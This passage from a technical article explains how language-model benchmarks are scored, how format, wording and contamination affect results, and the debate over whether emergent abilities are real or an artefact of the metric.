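| Wrong | 0.14 | 0.467 | 0.14 | 0.424 |
| Wrong | 0.03 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.091 |
| Wrong | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.01 | 0.030 |

Before the change, the Brier score is $0.360 + 0.218 + 0.010 + 0.001$, or about 0.59, and accuracy is 0 because the answer is wrong. Afterwards, the Brier score is about 0.49 and accuracy is 1 because the answer is right. The choice of metric can therefore make a small, gradual improvement look sudden.

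Accuracy also depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong options, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* If the correct option stays at 0.12 but the other 0.18 is divided equally among the three wrong ones, each wrong option gets 0.06. The correct option still has 0.40 of the four options' total probability, but it is now the most probable option, so accuracy is 1.

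In another method, evaluators leave the options out of the prompt and calculate the probability of each answer's full text as a continuation of the question. This means multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which favours short answers. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.30, and another is two tokens with a probability of 0.50 each. The second option's probability is 0.25, so it loses. If the evaluator divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, the averages are −1.20 and −0.69, and the second option wins. Evaluators can also divide by the number of characters, or compare the answer's probability with what it would be without the question. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on 15 base models. Dividing by characters worked best for every model on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation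 of a passage. On a set of science questions, the comparison with the answer's probability without the question worked best for every model.

### Scoring a free answer

When a question calls for a free-form answer, the model generates text, a program extracts the answer, and the evaluator compares it with a key. Exact match is the proportion of questions for which the extracted answer is identical to an accepted answer. Under a strict version, "a dozen" counts as wrong if the key contains only "12".

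The two scoring methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on English text and tested it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It scored 71.6% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts and 33.1% when it had to write an answer that exactly matched the key. They trained a second model on a Spanish translation of the same text and tested it in Spanish. The English model led by 5.3 points on the first method, but the two were level on the second. This is consistent with the models having learned much the same facts, though exact match may be too coarse to detect a small difference.

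Grading mathematical answers requires a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and such programs can have bugs. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* that a widely used testing package accepted only about 70% of the reference solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. They worked with its developers to correct it, but earlier scores from the package may be too low. Many evaluators now use another language model to judge the answers. These models can easily match "a dozen" to "12", but they tend to favour certain styles and longer answers.

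### Wording and format

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in both multiple-choice formats, without giving them examples. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Choosing a letter | Probability of the answer text |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 34.4 | 70.8 |
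| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3 | 78.0 |

Exam questions often require comparing the options, and an answer such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the others. HellaSwag is close to the text prediction that models learn in pretraining, but listing its options under letters turns it into a different kind of task.

Published comparisons can therefore depend on who ran the test. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores reported by different sources. On a public leaderboard that used answer texts, Meta's Llama3-8B scored 60.2% and the older Llama2-13B scored 59.4%. In Meta's own figures, which used letters, they scored 78.6% and 67.6%. Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping the better result for each model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open model, follows this rule for some tasks but uses only letters for MMLU because all the models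 it compares did much better that way.

Scores also depend on how the answers are worded. When Janeiro and colleagues replaced each correct answer with whichever paraphrase had the highest probability, the small English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points. Doing the same to the wrong answers lowered it by about 12. Any option benefits from having its best wording picked out of several, so neither figure measures hidden knowledge. They propose a fairer method that gives every option up to six wordings and scores each option by its best one. This reduced the differences between models trained on the same content to less than one point.

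Larger models are also sensitive to changes in the question. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions without changing their answers, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or irrelevant context. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. When a language model reworded the questions, Claude's score fell by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's fell by 5.7. A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places, so that figure alone doesn't show that scores changed much.

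Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results came from wording. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers a question correctly in a particular wording and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_{q}\!\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid q]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid q)\big],$$

where $q$ is the question. The first term is variation between questions, because some are harder than others, and the second is variation between wordings of the same question. Imagine a test of two questions, one that the model always gets right and one that it gets right in half the wordings. The terms are 0.0625 and 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the variation. In the real tests, it accounted for up to half. That is an upper limit, since each prompt was run only once and some of the variation may have been random.

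### Test questions in the training data

Many test questions come from the web, as does most pretraining text, so the two can overlap. To measure the effect, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of a model trained on no copies. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum. The advantage disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so these small models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

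Developers try to remove verbatim copies of test problems from training data, but some get through. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of one logic benchmark's test set in the reinforcement learning data of Olmo 3, an open model. The developers have since fixed the error. Equivalent problems in different words are much harder to filter out. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. They found equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

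They then fine-tuned models on data that included equivalents of some questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at a realistic rate of about 4 per 10,000 examples. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no equivalents in the data. This differs from the memorisation in the MATH experiment, perhaps because these models were much larger and trained on worked reasoning written by a stronger model. The experiment shows what this kind of contamination can do, but it doesn't mean that Olmo 3's published MuSR score was inflated, because the search had found no equivalents of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's own data.

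It is debatable whether every such match should count as contamination. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain one. A model that learns this from ordinary code has gained a real ability, but its score on the exercise doesn't show whether it could solve a problem unlike any in its training data.

### Knowing the answer but not the format

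A base model can fail a question about a fact it has learned because it handles the question's format badly. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 230 facts, such as the capital of France. They asked for each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

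If the model stored each fact in one place that every format could use, a fact available in one format should also be available in any other format the model had learned to handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it. Facts the model could produce in its own words usually became available in other formats too, but facts it could only recognise among options often did not.

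Some of these failures may have occurred because the model was still learning the format, since Elhelo and colleagues treated it as able to handle a format once it got a quarter of the facts right. They also found small sets of components whose removal damaged one fact in one format but barely affected it in the others, which suggests that the separation between formats is partly real. Either way, a test in a single format will miss some of what a model knows. The problem is worst for small base models, which often can't use lettered options at all, so Gu and colleagues kept the answer-text format for them.

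### Failing to draw out an ability

The general name for this problem is under-elicitation, which means that a model has an ability the test doesn't bring out. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much ability ordinary scores miss. They produced about 20 rewordings of each problem, used another model to check that the answer stayed the same, and tested eight models. Mistral-7B solved 9.0% of a set of hard mathematics problems in their original wording, but 46.6% in at least one wording. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of grade-school problems in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording, and 38.2% in every wording.

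These ranges exaggerate both hidden ability and fragility. Counting a problem as solved if any wording succeeds is like pass@k, because more attempts raise the score even if no wording is better than another. If a model had an independent 9% chance on each of 11 wordings, it would solve 65% of problems at least once, which is more than Mistral did. Similarly, a model that was right 95% of the time on each of 20 wordings would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. Thakur and colleagues removed randomness from the models' sampling, but a change of wording can still make an uncertain answer right or wrong.

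The HellaSwag results are better evidence of under-elicitation, because Lee and colleagues used one format for the whole test and didn't pick the best wording for each question. An evaluator who tried only answer letters would have concluded that the models were barely better than chance, even though their accuracy was twice as high with answer texts. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the evaluator has tried other prompts and formats.

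## What did the claim of emergent abilities say, and on what evidence?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and fifteen co-authors, mostly at Google, argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. They compared this to a phase transition in physics and traced the idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

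The claim based on the curve has two parts, that the change is sharp and that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. Either can be true without the other. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, while a share price can drift gradually to a level nobody predicted. The short definition requires neither sharpness nor unpredictability, since an ability that improved steadily from nothing would also satisfy it.

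### The cases

The table lists some of the thresholds from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. LaMDA is a family of Google dialogue models, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer with a common falsehood.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2 \times 10^{22}$ |
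| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |

Word in Context, which GPT-3 failed and PaLM passed, was another case. For three-digit addition alone, Berti and colleagues give accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

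These figures are weaker evidence of a sudden rise than they seem, because the models differed so much in training compute. The largest version of GPT-3 used about 14 times the training compute of the next largest. For Gopher the factor was 43, and for Chinchilla it was 66. Gopher's and Chinchilla's MMLU scores rose from chance somewhere within those gaps, but either a steady or a sudden rise could have produced the same scores at each end.

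Two of the co-authors also sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They classified 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as flat, meaning that no model beat chance. The other 40 were too noisy, unrelated to scale or otherwise hard to classify. No clear pattern separated the emergent tasks from the rest. Arithmetic and mathematics, which had supplied some of the earliest examples of emergence, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

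### Chain-of-thought prompting

Some techniques also seemed to help only large models. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt's worked examples include the reasoning as well as the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight such examples and tried them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. The GPT-3 versions had probably also been instruction-tuned.

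| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. In large models, the steps themselves seem to matter. When Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or give the reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning.

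*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* puts the threshold for this technique at about $10^{23}$ operations, the training compute of the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA. The original results don't fit a single threshold very well. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained 20 points, compared with 2.5 for the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA, although it had only about 2.4 times the compute. On MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 26.2% to 30.5%, though it was trained with less than $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

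Much smaller models can learn to work step by step if they are trained for it directly. In the same list of emergent abilities, fine-tuning LaMDA models to write out the steps of eight-digit addition helped from 40 million parameters upwards. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes models of about 1 million parameters that learned a simple form of step-by-step reasoning on problems with nested brackets. The $10^{23}$ figure is therefore at most a threshold for picking up the procedure from a few examples in ordinary language.

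### What the 2022 paper conceded

Wei and his co-authors thought their thresholds could change. They pointed out that the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though it had fewer parameters and used less training compute. They suggested that better data and a different architecture might explain this, and that later training methods could lower the thresholds further.

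"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" acknowledges that the scoring could hide gradual progress, because exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. The paper therefore reports the cross-entropy loss of LaMDA models on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, the loss improved with scale even while the scores stayed close to chance.

A model's loss can fall without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a small model answers questions with two options, and gives the correct option a probability of 0.99 on half of them and 0.01 on the other half. Its accuracy is 50% and its average loss is 2.31. A larger model that gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead also has an accuracy of 50%, but its loss is only 0.71 because it is less confident in its mistakes. Something like this happened on the three multiple-choice tasks among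 the six. The average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect options rose together at first, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two averages separated only at a larger scale, where accuracy also rose.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* argues against the suggestion that exact match created the jumps, noting that they also occur on classification tasks such as MMLU, TruthfulQA and Word in Context, where the model only has to choose an option. On three tasks with written answers, the jump also appeared under metrics that give partial credit. This is a good reply to the narrow objection about exact match, but accuracy on a multiple-choice question is also all or nothing, and critics soon argued that it too can make gradual gains look sudden.

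### Why model size is a poor axis

The arithmetic results show that neither parameter count nor training compute determines the point at which an ability appears. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 could do the arithmetic and a 29-billion-parameter LaMDA could not, though the two had almost exactly the same training compute.

A year later, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer case. Meta trained the LLaMA models on far more text than was usual for their size. The table sorts some MMLU scores by training compute, estimated as $6ND$ for LLaMA.

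| Model | Parameters | Training compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 25.4 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | $4.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 35.1 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | $7.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 46.9 |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 57.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 53.7 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 43.9 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 63.4 |

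LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 with a quarter of the compute and less than a tenth of the parameters. The smallest LLaMA scored ten points above chance at a scale where PaLM scored no better than chance. LLaMA's scores also rise fairly evenly from one model size to the next, with no flat stretch, although a smaller model might have shown one.

Much smaller models now pass the same tests. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists an MMLU score of 47.5 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from 2024. It lists 70.7 for a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model from 2025, slightly above the 69.3 of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 300-million-parameter model from Alibaba that is small enough to run on a phone. The base model scored 47.1 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. After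 post-training, it solved 54.4% of GSM8K problems, close to PaLM's score. Its pretraining took about $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly a fortieth of GPT-3's, not counting the compute of the larger models that enriched its training text and served as teachers in post-training.

Models of the same size, trained with the same compute, can differ in ability because of their data. *It's All Training* (2026) compared three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text. Two were trained on existing documents, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. They scored 24.0% and 25.6% on MMLU, which is about chance, even after fine-tuning on practice questions in the same format. The third was trained on text that language models had generated from Wikipedia articles, including questions, answers and written-out reasoning. It averaged 42.2% over 22 multiple-choice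 tests, 16 to 17 points more than the other two. Each model was trained only once, and the generated text included multiple-choice questions, so part of the lead may come from familiarity with the tests. Still, a developer who had tried only the first two datasets might have concluded that 600 million parameters were too few to do better.

Size still matters for knowing many separate facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual questions to estimate how large a model is. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which beats GPT-3 on MMLU, scored only 0.17 on them, while NVIDIA models with 9, 30 and 120 billion parameters scored 0.34, 0.45 and 0.61.

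If the threshold depends on the training recipe, a graph that mixes many recipes should look smooth. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang found this in 2025 when they analysed two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and saw no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. Averages across model families can't rule out sharp jumps within a family, because jumps at different sizes would blur into a gradual slope.

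### When larger models do worse

Some scores fall as models grow. A likely cause is that larger models also learn unhelpful patterns better. For example, if a prompt asks for a famous quotation with one word changed, a model that has memorised the original more firmly may be more likely to give the original wording. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $100,000 for important tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to submit a dataset and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

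Several of these curves turned upwards again in even larger models, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) warns that this doesn't mean the tasks are solved. On many of them, the largest model still did no better than the smallest or scored close to chance. Performance on four tasks kept getting worse in the standard setup, though worked examples or chain-of-thought prompts could change the pattern.

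GPT-3's results on TruthfulQA, with written answers, are a small example of a U-shaped curve. Touvron and colleagues list the share of truthful answers as 0.31 for a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, 0.22 at 6 billion and 0.28 at 175 billion. LLaMA's share rose at every step, from 0.33 at 7 billion parameters to 0.57 at 65 billion. Anyone extrapolating from the two smaller GPT-3 models would have predicted a further fall. U-shaped curves therefore support the claim that small models' results can be a poor basis for predicting those of large models, even where scores don't change sharply.

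### What should count as emergence?

In 2023 Sheng Lu and colleagues argued that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge account for most of the supposed emergent abilities. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did barely better than chance on all but two tasks. One exception was a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which a model can answer from memory. The other tested the grammar of nonsense words, and Wei and his co-authors had already classed it as improving smoothly.

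Lu's group may have underestimated the models, since removing the examples also removes information about what the task is and how to answer. And if small models can't learn in context while large ones can, in-context learning is itself emergent by the 2022 definition. Even so, researchers would have one general ability to explain instead of dozens. Lu and colleagues also concluded that instruction tuning doesn't produce genuine reasoning. Berti and colleagues doubt this holds for newer models, which do well on hard mathematics and science. But those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so they are a poor test of what scale or instruction tuning does alone.

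Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to the definition itself. In complexity science, they argue, a property is emergent when a system reorganises so that a new and simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. An engineer can use water's pressure and total mass to predict its flow without following each molecule. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explain how it does a task, without tracking the individual weights. By this definition, a jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may suddenly start working when a programmer adds a missing final loop, but nobody would call that emergence.

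Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In physics, it arises from simple parts following simple rules, as when molecules form a crystal. A language model absorbs structure from a vast body of human text, and training adjusts each weight individually. They think its abilities may be better described as learned, or even programmed, and want evidence from inside the network before calling any of them emergent. They add that "scale" is unlike temperature, the usual control in a phase transition, because it combines many interacting parameters with a large and varied body of text.

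Many other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it, which would include the 58 BIG-Bench tasks that improved smoothly. Whether a single model counts as a case of emergence can also depend on the definition. The Othello network learned to represent the board without any increase in scale, so the 2022 definition does not cover it, but Krakauer and colleagues consider it a possible case of emergence. They call the evidence that the network relies on this representation weak. That seems too strict, since changing the represented board changed the network's moves to match.

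## How much of a sudden jump can the choice of metric create?

A year after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring. They defined an emergent ability as a sharp and unpredictable change in a model family's outputs on a particular task as scale increases. They claimed that the outputs often improve gradually and only the score jumps. If so, rescoring the same outputs with a different metric should remove the jump. They attributed the jumps to a combination of three things: a metric that distorts the error rate per token, a test with too few questions to detect rare successes, and too few large models to fill in the curve.

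### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose that a model with $N$ parameters has an average loss per token on the right answers of

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. (The loss is $\ell$ here because $L$ will be the length of the answer.) Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law only as an illustration, and another smooth curve would do. In arithmetic each position has one right token, so undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the chance of getting a token right:

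$$p = e^{-\ell(N)}.$$

Now take an answer of $L$ tokens and count it as right only if every token is right. If each token succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all right}) \approx p^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p).$$

Exact match multiplies together each token's chance of being right, while the expected number of wrong tokens is the sum of each token's chance of being wrong. The table compares the two metrics for five-token answers.

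| Chance of getting a token right | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 95% | 0.05 |

Going from 0.20 to 0.50 removes 1.5 mistakes per answer but raises exact match by only three points, while going from 0.50 to 0.90 removes two mistakes and raises it by 56 points.

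We can roughly check whether this effect is large enough using GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, which was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. According to the formula, the loss on the whole answer, $L\,\ell(N)$, is minus the logarithm of the accuracy. This loss is 4.61 at 6 billion parameters and 2.53 at 13 billion, which implies an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.78. If the same power law continues to 175 billion parameters, the loss falls to 0.34 and accuracy reaches 72%, close to the actual 80%. The fit uses only two rounded figures, but a smooth power law can evidently produce a rise of this size.

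The loss on additions apparently fell much faster than the loss on ordinary text, and scoring by exact match doesn't explain that difference. The exponent of 0.78 in the same calculation is much larger than the 0.34 that Hoffmann's group fitted for the effect of model size on text in general. With an exponent of 0.34, accuracy would have reached only 35% at 175 billion parameters.

Under this formula, longer answers move the accuracy curve to the right on a graph with a logarithmic size axis but don't make it steeper either, because multiplying the loss by $L$ has the same effect as increasing the constant $c$. For any length, the loss has to fall by a factor of 22 to take accuracy from 10% to 90%, which requires about 50 times as many parameters if the exponent is 0.78. Long answers keep the accuracy of small models near zero, so the curve starts flat, and the rise looks abrupt if the next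 few models are far apart in size.

### Why a short test shows zero

A model with a 0.20 chance of getting each token right gets 0.032% of five-token answers right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 97% chance of getting none right. An evaluator would need 3,125 questions to expect one right answer, and about 9,400 for a 95% chance of at least one. Measuring the rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value would take about 78,000 questions.

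Counting wrong tokens requires far less data than exact match. The original 100 questions contain 500 answer tokens, of which the model would get about 100 right. If the tokens are independent, the estimated success rate per token is 20%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. That is easily precise enough to distinguish this model from one with no ability at the task, which exact match can't do with the same questions.

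An evaluator can sample more answers to the same questions instead of writing more questions. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled until a model had answered a question correctly once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts, then divided the number of successes by the number of attempts. Small models had success rates of around $10^{-5}$, which an ordinary test would show as zero, and the rates rose steadily with model size. One task, naming a film from a row of emoji, is a common example of an emergent ability. Their largest model, with 2.4 billion parameters, succeeded at it in 0.26% of attempts. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options already gives 25% and obscures small gains.

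### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After two worked examples, the models had to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers or add a pair of four-digit numbers. When scored by exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar sudden jump as model size increased.

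They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the right answer. This is roughly the number of wrong tokens in the formula, plus a penalty for outputs of the wrong length. Edit distance fell gradually as models got larger, and rose roughly in proportion to answer length. Next they generated more test questions and went back to exact match. Even the smallest model now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies.

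Berti and colleagues are not persuaded, partly because the graph with the extra questions has a logarithmic accuracy axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one from 1% to 10%. They consider a rise from 10% to 100% a significant jump however it is drawn. They also find the edit-distance curves less regular than the paper suggests, and point out that the paper gives no error bounds or statistical tests to support the match between data and formula.

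The complaint about the axis is fair when it comes to the size of the last step. But the extra questions do show that the small models scored above zero, which matters for the claim that an ability was absent. A more serious weakness is that the choice of models was limited to those OpenAI made available. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and a steady rise and an abrupt one between those two sizes would give the same four points under either metric.

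### Which BIG-Bench metrics show jumps

Other model families were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results. BIG-Bench tasks use 39 preferred metrics between them. If jumps came from the models, the argument goes, they should appear under every reasonable metric for a task. To look for them, they calculated an emergence score for each combination of task, metric and model family. With results $y_i$ in order of model size, the score is

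$$\pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}},$$

with a plus sign if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. A high score means that the total change is much larger than the typical step from one model to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues then used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. Those cases involved only 4 of the 39 metrics, and over 92% of them used either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match.

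According to Berti and colleagues, the cutoff for the emergence score was 100, which they think is too strict. In their example, four models in a family score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. This objection doesn't affect the hand-annotated cases. The 92% figure, however, means little unless we know how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics. Most jumps would appear under a metric that most tasks use, even if the metric had no part in causing them.

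Chance may also explain some of the cases. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families by the paper's count. Multiplying these gives roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million), and a search through that many noisy curves will find some that look like jumps.

Google's LaMDA models allowed a more direct test because their outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump in multiple-choice accuracy, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities. Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks and say that one of them showed no jump under the original metric either. Other researchers have reported jumps that remain under continuous metrics, for example on MMLU in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024).

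Compounding over many tokens can't cause a jump on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, but a threshold can. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats this as a general mechanism in which each result has an underlying score $Z$ that changes smoothly with scale, and the benchmark reports only how often $Z$ exceeds some value $\tau$. Accuracy on a single question then flips from 0 to 1, but the average over a test jumps only if many questions flip at about the same scale. If one question flips at 1 billion parameters, another at 3 billion and another at 10 billion, the average rises gradually.

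A discontinuous metric is therefore not enough to make MMLU scores jump. Something must also cause the model to start getting thousands of different questions right at about the same time. This could be the test's format, since a model that can't yet use lettered options will do badly on all the questions, whatever it knows about each subject.

### Making jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a metric that counts only the images whose error is below a cutoff. For some cutoffs, the score stayed near zero as the networks grew, then rose suddenly.

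Convolutional networks classifying handwritten digits and Transformers classifying handwritten characters both showed a similar jump when scored on getting several images in a row right. For instance, if each answer is independent of the others, a classifier that is right on 60% of images will get five in a row right 8% of the time, and one that is right on 90% will do so 59% of the time.

These experiments show that a metric can turn smooth improvement into a jump, but not that this is what happened in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues became more cautious about the second point. In the May 2023 preprint, they called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the final version, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that others might really appear abruptly. Both versions include a warning not to read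 the paper as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Tokens are not alike

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is false and that the error rate per token isn't constant. They keep the approximation because it reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

For exact match, independence between tokens matters less than it seems. When a model samples an answer, the probability that the whole answer is right is the product of the probabilities of each right token given the right ones before it. Hu and colleagues start from this product, which holds however strongly the tokens depend on one another. Simplifying it to $p^L$ requires assuming that the probabilities are about the same at every position and for every question.

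In arithmetic, the digits of an answer clearly aren't equally hard to predict. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two Llama 2 models confidently predicted the first digit of 592 × 392 = 232,064, which seems to require the whole multiplication, but couldn't predict the last digit, which requires only 2 × 2. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) finds instead that the digits at both ends of a product are easy and the middle ones are hard.

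When the chance of getting a token right varies, exact-match accuracy can be higher or lower than $p^L$ predicts. Suppose a model has a 0.99 chance of getting each of the first four tokens of an answer right and a 0.20 chance on the fifth. The average is 0.83, for which $p^L$ gives an exact match of 40%, but the real figure is 19%. From there, accuracy rises almost in proportion to the chance on the hard token, so compounding adds little steepness. If a model instead gets every token right on half the questions and every token wrong on the rest, half its tokens are right, and exact match is 50%, not the 3% that $p^L$ gives. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) addresses the first problem by using two error rates, one for a few key tokens and a much lower one for all the others.

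Over long outputs, mistakes also cause more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them keep a running total as one word arrived per turn. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of getting every total right fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, a larger share of wrong totals led to lower accuracy at turn 100. Larger models were still affected, but Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering were not.

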